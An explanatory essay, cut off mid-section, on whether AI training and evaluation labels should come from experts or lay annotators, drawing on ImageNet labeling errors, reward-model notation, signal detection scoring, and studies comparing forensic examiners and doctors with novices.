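# When Experts and Lay People Disagree: Whose Judgments Should AI Be Aligned To?

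## Where human judgments enter an AI system, and how a judge is scored

Developers train AI systems on answers or ratings that people have given, then test them against more answers or ratings, often also from people. Some of these people are experts, such as doctors or biologists. Others are lay judges, people without training in the field, whom a company may recruit online and pay by the task. The two groups often judge the same thing differently, and a developer then has to choose whose answer the system should learn. The choice depends partly on who is more often right. For some disagreements it also depends on who gets to decide, and being better informed may not settle that.

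ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image-recognition systems. Its popular 1,000-category version includes the black-footed ferret, an endangered, nocturnal species that few people ever see. ImageNet's makers collected candidate photographs through search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), each worker saw a batch of photographs, a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the photographs that fitted the definition. Several workers voted on each photograph, and it was added to the category only if a convincing majority said it fitted.

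Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 wildlife specialists check the animal photographs in the part of ImageNet used for testing. Of the 50 photographs in the black-footed ferret category, the specialists accepted two (the paper's table lists a 98 percent error rate, which implies one). Almost all the others showed pet ferrets indoors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, repeated the check with their own expert, who found one black-footed ferret and 40 domestic ones.

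The lay majority and the biologist give different names to the same animal, but ImageNet stores only one label per photograph. A system that learned to recognize a pet ferret would get no credit for the photograph. It could not give the right answer, because the 1,000 categories do not include the domestic ferret.

ImageNet's makers checked their labels by inspecting 1,500 test photographs by hand. They found five errors and reported 99.7 percent precision. Luccioni and Rolnick put the error rate for wild animals at 12.3 percent. Wild animals make up 27 percent of the categories, so at that rate a sample of 1,500 should contain about 50 mislabeled wild animals, in addition to any errors in other categories. The two teams may have defined "error" differently. But a checker who cannot tell one kind of ferret from another will approve the same mislabeled photographs that the voters approved,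 and Luccioni and Rolnick note that nobody consulted a wildlife expert when the dataset was built.

### Labels, reward models and judges

A label is the answer someone records for an item. The people a developer hires to write labels form the annotator pool, and the answer most of them give is the majority label. This method works fairly well for photographs of animals, but not for chatbot requests, because most have no single right reply. Developers of language models therefore also collect preference labels, for which a person reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one.

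*WorldPM* (2025) gives the standard notation. Each record holds a request x, two replies y₀ and y₁, and a label Y, which is 0 or 1 depending on which reply the person chose. From many such records a developer trains a reward model, a model that reads a request and a reply and returns a single number r, its score. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

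If the two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that y₁ is chosen is 50 percent. If y₁ is one point ahead, the chance is 73 percent, and at two points it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three quarters of a pool prefer one of two replies, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1 points.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference labels and fit the reward model, and then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. Through this last step, one person's judgment about two replies comes to affect millions of others. Lambert also notes that the chosen reply only had to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. The score does not record who chose or why, although the choice of people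 matters, since Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that expert and crowd pools pick opposite winners on some items. Human preferences have less influence where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, and Lambert treats training on such checks as a separate method.

Testing requires its own labels. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and an evaluation label is the answer or rating that researchers score a system's output against. ImageNet supplied both training photographs and a benchmark, so the same voting procedure shaped both what systems learned and how researchers graded them.

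Free text is harder to grade, because a good reply rarely matches a stored answer word for word. Many benchmarks now rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an evaluation of the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates, combines physicians' judgments with those of an LLM judge. The researchers took criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that physicians helped to write. They applied 41,180 of them to 3,474 summaries, and GPT-4.1 decided in each case whether the summary met the criterion. To check this judge, the researchers compared it with 6,200 grades that physicians had given to 3,000 earlier responses. It scored 0.707 on macro-F1, a measure that averages performance on "met" and "not met" and has a maximum of 1. Some of the shortfall probably comes from errors by the judge, but some may come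 from disagreement among physicians, because the comparison counted every physician's grade and no judge can match two that differ.

All these labels are distinct from the alignment target, which is the human judgments, preferences or values that developers want a system to match or serve. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, has a section on whom the model was aligned to. The labelers wrote and ranked the replies. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about awkward cases. Customers supplied the requests, but they do not represent everyone who uses language models, let alone everyone the models affect. The paper says explicitly that it does not claim any of these people are the right source of preferences.

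The target and the labels can reasonably come from different people. A hospital might want a chatbot to serve patients' goals for their treatment, but have pharmacists write the evaluation labels for questions about dosage. The ferret labels went wrong in a simpler way. ImageNet's makers used online workers' votes because those were the votes they could afford to collect in the millions, though presumably nobody wanted a system that matched those workers' beliefs about animals.

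### Who counts as an expert

Luccioni and Rolnick chose their specialists by credential, requiring at least graduate-level education in the relevant group of animals. Researchers could also choose specialists by reputation (what colleagues think of their skill) or by tested performance (how they score on questions with known answers). These three methods may select different people.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this with 123 professionals in six workshops, on subjects from public health to frog ecology. Participants recorded their qualifications, publications and years of experience. After brief introductions, they rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would do on factual questions in the field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed them, and answered again.

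People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94, depending on the workshop), even where most participants had just met. Colleagues' ratings also rose with years of experience in all six workshops. But reputation was a poor guide to accuracy. Its correlation with error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second, where a negative figure means that better-regarded people came closer to the truth. None of these correlations with error was statistically significant.

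That is weaker evidence against reputation than it may sound, because with 20 people in a room, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, and a handful of questions measures anyone's accuracy poorly. Nine of the twelve correlations favored the well-regarded. The results are about as consistent with a modest benefit of reputation as with no benefit, but they rule out the strong link that the participants themselves expected. The study also compared professionals with other professionals, so it doesn't show how far any of them would have beaten a lay person.

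Credentials have a mixed record too. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 people who work on natural resources and found no clear difference in accuracy by title, employer or age, although those who had published at least one report or article were better at judging their own certainty. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, however, found that formal qualification predicted accuracy. Healthcare workers with a pertinent qualification judged 85 percent of wounds correctly, against 73.1 percent for those with short work experience, while experience itself had no significant effect. A plausible reading is that a credential helps when it certifies training in the task being tested, whereas a doctorate in ecology covers much besides estimating quantities for a questionnaire.

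### What the two sides disagree about

Whether a photograph shows the species *Mustela nigripes* is a question of fact. If two people disagree about it, one of them is wrong, and it is less likely to be the one who knows more about ferrets. Expertise is most clearly relevant to factual disagreements like this, and they are the ones in which it makes sense to speak of ground truth, meaning the actual state of affairs, known independently of the judges being tested. Researchers often have to substitute a reference standard for ground truth, such as a biopsy or a panel. Luccioni and Rolnick used the majority judgment of up to three specialists who worked separately, and kept the original label when there was a tie.

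Whether the same photograph belongs in ImageNet's category is a slightly different question. Kisel and colleagues point out that the category's full name is "black-footed ferret, ferret, Mustela nigripes". In everyday English a "ferret" is the pet, so the workers who voted yes had the wrong species, but the animal did match one of the listed words. Disagreements like this concern what a category is for. One of Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists had the same problem with "cricket", which the specialist took to mean one family of insects, the Gryllidae. Katydids fall outside that family, but in Britain people call them bush-crickets, and the specialist conceded that a system that labels a katydid a cricket is not necessarily wrong. It depends on where one draws the boundary, and more entomology would not settle that. A survey of insect populations needs the narrow category, while an app for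 searching holiday photographs may well need the broad one.

Other disagreements are about what is better or right, such as which of two replies is more helpful, whether a joke is offensive, or how blunt a doctor should be. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate labeling errors, such as misread instructions or a misplaced click, from legitimate differences between people, which they call human label variation. They argue that annotators of preference data weigh factual accuracy, brevity and empathy differently, and that a dataset that keeps one label per pair erases these differences. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in more than 30 percent of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

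A preference label can reflect all of these disagreements at once. Suppose two annotators choose differently between two replies about a fever. One may have believed a false statement about dosage. They may have understood "helpful" differently, since the instructions didn't specify whom the reply should help. Or one may want more sympathy from a medical adviser. The recorded label is the same 0 or 1 in every case. An expert's knowledge corrects the mistake about dosage and has some bearing on what "helpful" should cover in a clinic, but it is far from obvious that it helps determine how much sympathy a patient should want.

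Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort labeling tasks along a similar line. When annotators label content that anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, disagreement is noise that a developer should remove. Tasks like spotting sexist language draw on the annotator's own background and beliefs, so disagreement is information to keep. Image classification falls in between. They also retell a warning from an earlier study of television, in which researchers used very detailed rules to push annotators toward agreement. The annotators agreed, but they placed *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which shows that high agreement can simply mean everyone followed the same odd rule.

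The scale is useful, but it doesn't separate tasks that are hard to observe from tasks that have more than one right answer. A task can be hard to observe and still have only one. Untrained people can barely tell a pet ferret from a polecat, so they will disagree about which is which. That disagreement reflects differences in knowledge, and a developer who preserved it as a diversity of perspectives would be keeping wrong answers.

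### Scoring a judge when the truth is known

For factual questions, researchers can measure how good a judge is. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that is a good model for doing this. It compared 44 fingerprint examiners, experts by credential who were qualified and practicing in court, with 44 novices matched on age, gender and education. Each person examined 24 pairs of prints. In half of the pairs both prints came from the same finger, and in the other half they came from different people. The researchers took the pairs from real case files, chose them for difficulty, and knew the true answer for each. Each examiner saw the same pairs as one novice, so neither group could get an easier test.

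Participants rated each pair from 1 ("sure different") to 12 ("sure same") and got no feedback. The researchers counted ratings of 7 and above as "same". The table gives each group's pooled answers. The last two rows are calculated from the counts.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source pairs: answered "same" (hits) | 396 of 515 (76.9%) | 362 of 515 (70.3%) |
| Same-source pairs: answered "different" (misses) | 119 (23.1%) | 153 (29.7%) |
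| Different-source pairs: answered "different" (correct rejections) | 477 of 541 (88.2%) | 259 of 541 (47.9%) |
| Different-source pairs: answered "same" (false alarms) | 64 (11.8%) | 282 (52.1%) |
| All pairs: answered correctly | 82.7% | 58.8% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| Response bias, c | +0.22 | −0.29 |

Novices were almost as good as the examiners on matching pairs. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups came from non-matching pairs, which novices called "same" more often than not. A test with only matching pairs would have missed this difference. The workers who produced the ferret labels made a similar error by saying yes to the wrong animal.

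The novices' high rate of false alarms could mean that they cannot see the difference between matching and non-matching pairs, or that they see it but say "same" too readily. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century, separates these explanations. It assumes that each pair gives the judge an impression of similarity. Matching pairs give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so the two kinds of pairs form overlapping bell curves. The judge sets a cutoff and answers "same" whenever the impression exceeds it.

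Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, and its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"). To estimate it, one takes the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F and converts each to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For the experts, z(0.769) is 0.735 and z(0.118) is −1.184, so d′ is 0.735 + 1.184 = 1.92. For the novices, z(0.703) is 0.533 and z(0.521) is 0.053, so d′ is 0.48. The average matching pair therefore looks almost two standard deviations more alike than the average non-matching pair to an expert, and about half a standard deviation more alike to a novice. On the same assumptions, if shown one pair of each kind side by side, a judge with the experts' d′ would pick out the matching pair about 91 percent of the time and a judge with the novices' d′ about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent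 for guessing.

Response bias is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means the judge leans neither way. The experts' c was +0.22, which means they needed somewhat more similarity than a neutral judge before saying "same", and so leaned toward "different" when unsure. The novices, at −0.29, leaned toward "same". In a courtroom, a false match can convict an innocent person, so the experts' lean is safer for a defendant. But this lean is a policy that novices could be asked to adopt too, and doing so would not change their d′.

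These figures describe groups, since they come from answers pooled across 44 people, and they assume bell curves of equal width. Robson and colleagues also caution that the examiners worked under time limits and without their usual tools, so the 17 percent of answers they got wrong is not an estimate of error rates in casework.

### Why percent correct misleads

The share of correct answers, 82.7 percent for experts and 58.8 percent for novices, ranks the groups correctly here, mainly because the test had nearly equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. A different mix would change these figures even if nobody's skill changed. If 90 percent of the pairs had matched, the hit and rejection rates in the table would put experts at 78 percent correct and novices at 68. If only 10 percent had matched, experts would be at 87 and novices at 50, widening the gap from 10 points to 37. In the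 test with 90 percent matches, a person who always answered "same" without looking would score 90 percent, higher than either group.

A strong enough bias lowers a judge's score even in a balanced test. For example, two judges might both have the experts' d′ of 1.92. One sets a neutral cutoff and gets 83 percent right. The other is very cautious, with c at 1.5, and says "same" only when the resemblance is overwhelming. The second judge gets 64 percent right, hardly better than a novice, despite being just as able to tell matching prints from non-matching ones.

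A judge's score also depends on how heavily one penalizes the answer "inconclusive", which forensic examiners may give in real cases. Robson and colleagues discuss a handwriting study by Bird and colleagues in which professional examiners were right on 73 percent of trials, wrong on 4 percent and undecided on 23 percent. Novices were right more often, on 80 percent of trials, but were wrong on 12 percent and undecided on 8 percent. If one drops the undecided trials, the examiners score higher, with 95 percent correct against 87 percent for the novices. If one counts an undecided answer as half right, the two groups are almost level, with 84.5 percent for the examiners and 84 percent for the novices.

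Dropping the undecided trials also inflates d′. Robson and colleagues recoded their own experts' least certain ratings, the 6s and 7s, as "inconclusive". Excluding those pairs raises the experts' d′ from 1.92 to about 2.18, even though the experts made no new judgments. They recommend instead asking judges which answer they would give if forced to choose and, separately, whether the evidence is good enough to decide. Anyone who collects labels for an AI system faces the same problem whenever annotators can skip an item or mark a tie.

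A judge's confidence can be scored as well as used to sort answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a judge says "80 percent sure" on 50 questions. If 40 of the answers are right, the judge is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, or 60 percent, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The same applies to ranges. Burgman and colleagues asked for a lowest and a highest plausible value, and if someone was 80 percent confident in each range, about eight in ten of those ranges should have contained the true value.

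Good calibration does not imply much skill. On a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching fingerprints, a person who flips a coin for every answer and reports 50 percent confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but has a d′ of zero. These answers are useless, though they won't mislead anyone who takes the stated confidence into account. An examiner who discriminates very well can still be badly calibrated, for example by claiming certainty about answers that are right nine times in ten. The examiner's answers are useful, but they deserve less confidence than the examiner states, and only testing can show how much less.

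## Forensic examiners compared with novices

Fingerprint examiners have testified in criminal courts for more than a century, and some have claimed to be infallible. For most of that time, nobody had run a controlled experiment on whether they match prints better than other people. *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) reports one that compared 37 qualified, practicing examiners from five Australian police organizations with 37 undergraduates.

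The researchers used 36 simulated crime-scene prints from known fingers, because in casework nobody knows for certain whose finger left a print. A qualified examiner confirmed that each had enough detail for an identification. Every participant compared each of the 36 with a second print. The second print came from the same finger in 12 cases and was a stranger's print picked at random in another 12. In the remaining 12, it was a stranger's print that was the closest wrong candidate the researchers could obtain from a search of Australia's national database. Participants answered on the same 12-point scale as Robson and colleagues and could not answer "inconclusive".

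Examiners recognized 92.1 percent of the matching pairs. They wrongly declared a match on 3 of the 444 lookalike pairs, or 0.68 percent, and on none of the random pairs. The students declared a match on 55.2 percent of the lookalikes. Examiners did better than students on all three kinds of pair, by far most clearly on the lookalikes. The examiners' results on matching and lookalike pairs give a d′ of about 3.9 and a response bias of about +0.5, which means they could tell the two kinds apart very well and leaned toward answering "different".

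In an experiment by Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy, fingerprint examiners made three mistakes in 444 trials, an error rate of 0.68 percent. In *Expertise in Fingerprint Identification* (2013), the researchers called it unjustified to infer that fingerprint identification in general has this error rate, and in a conference abstract, *Evidence for Expertise in Fingerprint Identification* (2013), they called the inference disingenuous. They had designed the experiment to learn whether examiners outperform ordinary people and which of the two errors examiners make more often. This required control over the prints, which made the test less realistic. Even on this test, three mistakes in 444 trials are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 percent.

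The false-match rate can also vary widely between tests. In the later experiment by Robson and colleagues, which used difficult pairs and limited time, examiners made false matches about 17 times as often as in the earlier test. Neither figure is the error rate of the profession. The wide gap between examiners and novices on prints that do not match appeared in both tests, despite the different materials.

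### Large tests of working examiners

Estimating how often working examiners err requires many more examiners, and prints of the quality they normally see. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), a study by the FBI and the research company Noblis, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. The non-matching pairs were difficult and came from searches of a database covering 58 million people. In this black-box study, the researchers recorded the examiners' conclusions without asking how they reached them. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out or answer "inconclusive". They could also reject a crime-scene print as having no value before they saw the print it was paired with, and they did so in 23 percent of cases.

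The 169 examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, or 0.1 percent, and five examiners made all of them. False exclusions were far more common, occurring in 7.5 percent of comparisons of matching pairs, and 85 percent of examiners made at least one. Yet 65 percent of participants said they were unaware of ever having made one since their training. This is understandable, because an examiner who wrongly excludes a suspect will seldom hear about it.

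In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues repeated the exercise with 156 examiners and a larger FBI database, which can turn up closer lookalikes. They reported false matches on 0.2 percent of non-matching pairs and false exclusions on 4.2 percent of matching ones. The false exclusion rate is a share of all responses, including those where examiners rejected the print as worthless. The 2011 rate is 5.3 percent when counted the same way, so the change is smaller than it looks. One participant made most of the false matches, so when an error is this rare, a study's overall rate can depend on whether one particular person took part.

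Researchers have run similar studies on other kinds of evidence. *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons* covers palm prints, and *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* covers bullets and spent cartridge cases. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) gave 86 examiners up to 100 comparisons each. The non-matching samples came from writers whose handwriting looked alike to a lay person.

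| Evidence | Examiners | False matches (share of different-source comparisons) | False exclusions (share of same-source comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Palm prints | 226 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets | 173 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Cartridge cases | 173 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Handwriting | 86 | 3.1% | 1.1% |

In every row except handwriting, examiners wrongly exclude more often than they wrongly match. Writers are harder to rule out because a person's handwriting changes with mood, medication, the pen and the surface, so two samples that differ may still come from the same person. The examiners chose among five answers. When two samples came from different writers, they said so definitely in only 29.6 percent of trials and said "probably not" in another 47.8 percent. The 3.1 percent in the table leaves out the 4.8 percent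 of different-writer trials in which they wrongly answered "probably written".

Low error rates in the large fingerprint and handwriting studies don't by themselves demonstrate skill, because none of the studies tested novices and because an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every comparison would have an error rate of zero.

### Skill and caution

The experiments with novices suggest that examiners avoid false matches partly through better discrimination and partly through caution.

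In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) tried to identify the source of examiners' skill by limiting the information they had. In one experiment, they added so much visual noise to the prints that three examiners judged them too unclear for an identification. Thirteen other examiners still got 87.2 percent of the pairs right, against 71.9 percent for 30 students. A third of the pairs were easy, unrelated prints. The examiners were as accurate on lookalikes as on matching pairs, whereas the students were much worse on lookalikes. In another experiment, the prints appeared for only two seconds, and the examiners again did better, particularly on lookalikes. But both groups performed at about chance on a test of long-term memory for prints. The examiners' advantage seems to be in comparing two patterns, and much of it appears before they have had time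 to work through the details one by one.

Examiners also outperform lay people at authenticating signatures. In *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, lay people accepted 6.47 percent of non-genuine signatures as authentic and examiners accepted 0.49 percent, a thirteenfold difference. Lay people rejected 26.1 percent of authentic signatures and examiners 7.05 percent, a little under fourfold. The researchers offered groups of lay people different financial incentives and found no significant difference between the groups, which makes it less likely that the lay people weren't trying. These lay people wrongly rejected signatures more often than they wrongly accepted them, whereas the fingerprint novices leaned toward saying "same". The direction of novices' bias therefore seems to depend on the task.

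Ulery and colleagues give three reasons why their examiners excluded non-matching prints more often than they identified matching ones. Ruling out a finger usually takes less information than identifying it, and the matching pairs in their test included more poor-quality prints. The third reason, the only one that involves caution in the usual sense, is that examiners work in a culture that treats a false match as the worse mistake.

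Examiners also differ widely in how cautious they are. On matching pairs in the 2011 study, some reached a definite conclusion 15 percent of the time and others 64 percent. One examiner made no false exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5 percent of non-matching pairs and identified only 16 percent of matching ones. Certified examiners reached conclusions more often than uncertified ones, with no significant difference in accuracy. Length of experience did not correlate significantly with the rates of correct matches, correct exclusions or false exclusions.

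An examiner's declared match therefore deserves more trust than an exclusion. In the 2011 test, 99.8 percent of declared matches were correct, compared with 88.9 percent of exclusions. These figures depend on the mix of pairs, and 59 percent of the comparisons used to calculate them were of matching prints. If a developer used these answers as labels to train a fingerprint program, about one in nine "different" labels would be wrong, but hardly any "same" labels would be.

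### Who did better when some would not answer

In *Forensic Document Examiners' Skill in Distinguishing Between Natural and Disguised Handwriting Behaviors*, Bird, Found and Rogers (2010) asked examiners and lay people whether writing was natural or disguised. The lay people were right more often than the examiners (80 percent of trials against 73), but they were also wrong more often (12 percent against 4) and left fewer trials undecided (8 percent against 23).

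To settle on a winner, one has to decide what an undecided answer is worth. Let w be the credit for "inconclusive", where 1 is the credit for a right answer:

Examiners' score = 73 + 23w

Novices' score = 80 + 8w

The novices lead by 7 points if "inconclusive" answers get no credit, but the examiners lead by 8 if those answers get full credit, which is how forensic studies have generally computed their published error rates. The two groups score equally when the credit, w, is 7/15, or about 0.47, so the half-credit rule puts them almost level.

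Since the point of declining to answer is to avoid a harmful mistake, it may be better to penalize wrong answers than to give undecided ones a fixed credit. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an undecided answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. The examiners then score 73 − 4k and the novices 80 − 12k, so the examiners score higher when k exceeds 7/8. In a criminal trial, a false statement about a document surely does more harm than a true one does good, so the examiners' record is better there. For sorting a large archive where someone will check the results anyway, k might be close to zero, and the novices would be more useful.

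Per 100 trials, the novices answered 15 more than the examiners did, and had 7 more right and 8 more wrong. Tossing a coin on the extra 15 would have given about the same result. If examiners can do no better than chance on the trials they decline, then the two groups were about equally good at spotting disguise and differed mainly in their willingness to guess.

There are reasons to doubt that assumption. Thompson and Tangen's examiners did well on prints that other examiners had called too noisy to identify. In the 2011 fingerprint study, examiners marked some pairs as inconclusive but with corresponding features, and 80.6 percent of those pairs matched, compared with 59 percent of all comparisons. Examiners evidently know something about at least some of the pairs they leave undecided. If Bird and colleagues had required an answer on every trial, and both groups had been right on 60 percent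 of their undecided trials, the examiners would have scored about 87 percent overall and the novices about 85. That would be a small but real advantage, which the published percentages cannot confirm.

The same choice of scoring has a much larger effect on the fingerprint figures. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated the 2011 error rates with every inconclusive answer counted as an error. The rate rose from 0.1 to 21 percent for non-matching pairs and from 7.5 to 55 percent for matching pairs. They call this scoring extreme, since some prints are too smudged for anyone to identify. But counting every inconclusive answer as correct is generous, because it gives credit to an examiner who could have reached the right answer and did not.

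Luby and Kadane propose to divide the blame. Imagine eight examiners and four pairs of prints, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. Perhaps two of the examiners never commit themselves and the other six always do, in which case the undecided answers reflect the examiners. Or perhaps everyone is stumped by the same one pair, in which case they reflect the prints. Real results fall in between, so one measures how much the inconclusive rate varies from examiner to examiner and from pair to pair:

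Share due to examiners = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

For many pairs in the 2011 data, either every examiner who saw the pair reached a conclusion or none did. The bullet examiners varied more. Some never answered "inconclusive", and others did so more than 90 percent of the time. Laboratory rules may explain part of this variation. The FBI, whose examiners were not in the bullet study, does not let examiners exclude a bullet on its individual marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model, and other laboratories may follow the same policy. Without such a gun, an examiner under this rule will answer "inconclusive" however plainly the individual marks on two bullets differ. Someone collecting labels could use the same calculation to see whether annotators skip items because the items are hard or because particular annotators are timid.

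### Faces and confidence

Unlike the other fields, face comparison has super-recognizers, untrained lay people with unusual natural ability. *Confidence judgments are associated with face identification accuracy* (Jeckeln, Mamassian and O'Toole, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues that compared super-recognizers with professionals. Participants rated pairs of photographs on a scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Super-recognizers were as accurate as professional face examiners, followed by fingerprint examiners, with students far behind. A developer who selected people by job title would therefore miss some of the best judges available.

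Phillips and colleagues also tested four face-recognition programs, dating from 2015 to 2017, on the same photographs. Each newer program was more accurate, and the newest scored above the median face examiner. Examiners' answers are no longer an obvious standard for grading a program that accurate, so researchers need to test it on photographs of people whose identities they already know.

Face and fingerprint examiners kept to the middle of the scale and avoided the strongest ratings, while super-recognizers and students did not. Jeckeln and colleagues point out that the examiners may have been less sure, or that their training may have taught them not to commit strongly to an answer that could be wrong. The ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. But someone who judged reliability by these ratings would trust a confident student over a hesitant examiner who is right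 far more often.

Jeckeln and colleagues avoided the problem by not using a confidence scale. They showed 54 students sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and asked which was the odd one out. A neural network helped them choose sets in which the different people looked alike and the two photographs of the same person looked different. After every two sets, the students said which of their two answers was more likely to be right. Because they only had to compare their own answers, it didn't matter whether they habitually said "certain" or "fairly sure". The students' confidence was associated with their accuracy. This supports using confidence to rank a person's answers, but it doesn't show how often an answer given with "90 percent" confidence is right.

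Untrained people can do badly on that second question, and telling them about their mistakes does not always help. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 347 undergraduates acted as fingerprint examiners after a short training video. Some compared a crime-scene print with one suspect's print. Others compared it with a line-up of four prints, three of them from people known to be innocent, and were told of their error whenever they picked one of those three. The students with the line-up were more overconfident in the matches they declared, although the researchers had reason to expect that the feedback would reduce overconfidence. Forensic science students in a second experiment showed the same pattern. This is probably because a line-up is a harder task, and people's confidence tends to fall less than their accuracy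 as tasks get harder.

In 2018, Martire, Growns and Navarro tested a different kind of calibration by asking handwriting examiners and novices to estimate how common particular handwriting features are in the United States. Examiners need to know roughly how common a feature is to judge how much a match counts, because a feature that many writers share is weak evidence that two samples came from the same person. The examiners' estimates were only modestly more accurate than the novices', and their errors were large enough that the researchers questioned whether courts should rely on such estimates.

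### How far the skill carries

The fingerprint examiners outdid students at comparing faces, which raises the question of whether forensic skill is tied to one kind of evidence. In *Jack of all trades, master of one*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024) gave the same four tests to 85 face, fingerprint or firearms examiners and 93 novices recruited online. Each test had 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs. Three tests used faces, fingerprints and cartridge cases, and the fourth used prints from invented stamping tools, which nobody had trained on. The table gives each group's average d′.

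| Test | Novices (93) | Face examiners (13) | Fingerprint examiners (42) | Firearms examiners (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 | **2.19** | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 | 2.20 | **2.91** | 1.34 |
| Cartridge cases | 2.31 | 3.23 | 3.14 | **3.39** |
| Invented objects | 1.41 | 2.47 | 2.29 | 2.20 |

In each field, the specialists scored highest, and examiners from other fields still beat novices. The specialists' advantage varied by test. On cartridge cases, fingerprint examiners closed about three quarters of the gap in scores between novices and firearms examiners. On fingerprints, firearms examiners closed less than 40 percent of the gap between novices and fingerprint examiners. Based on these scores, novices shown one matching and one non-matching pair of fingerprints would pick out the match about 61 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for firearms examiners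 and 98 percent for fingerprint examiners.

Prior exposure cannot explain why examiners outperformed novices on invented objects. Examiners may have learned a general way of comparing patterns, or people who are good at comparing patterns may be more likely to enter the profession and stay. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody tested the examiners before they were trained. Motivation is a weaker explanation because the examiners reported less interest and effort than the novices, though they may still have tried harder in their own field.

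The study fell well short of its planned 50 examiners per field. It had only 13 face examiners, so the figures in that column are rough. Because of the shortfall, Growns and colleagues changed their planned analysis and treat the findings as exploratory. For the main comparisons, they grouped together all examiners from outside a field, so the evidence for a general advantage is stronger than the evidence for ranking any two specialties.

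Individual examiners also vary widely around these averages. Growns and colleagues cite a test modeled on casework in which face examiners scored from 0.72 to 0.99. The score is the chance of rating a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one, so guessing would give 0.5. In their own data, examiners' performance inside their field did not correlate significantly with their performance outside it (r = −0.09). Training may have made examiners within each field so similar in skill that little variation was left to correlate. Either way, an excellent record with cartridge cases is a poor basis for predicting whether an examiner will do better than other examiners at comparing faces, and a short test on faces would be a better one.

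## Doctors compared with trainees and lay people

Medical training improves people's judgment of medical images, much as forensic training improves their judgment of fingerprints. Crowe, Gilchrist and Kent (2018), in *New approaches to the analysis of eye movement behaviour across expertise*, tested 35 people on brain scans from a British hospital. The 18 novices were undergraduates in non-medical subjects. The ten medical students had learned brain anatomy but had no formal training in reading scans. The seven experts, chosen by credential, were two consultant neuroradiologists (specialists in brain images), two consultant neurologists and three trainee neuroradiologists.

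Each person looked at 32 separate slices for five seconds apiece, said whether there was a tumor, and chose a confidence level from "guess" to "definitely". Half the slices showed a tumor. In the table, a higher confidence figure means people were surer.

| | Novices (18) | Medical students (10) | Experts (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor slices judged correctly | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| Clear slices judged correctly | 79% | 84% | 90% |
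| Discrimination, d′ | 1.43 | 2.09 | 2.88 |
| Response bias, c | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Mean confidence, tumor slices | 1.47 | 2.07 | 2.61 |
| Mean confidence, clear slices | 1.29 | 1.88 | 2.15 |

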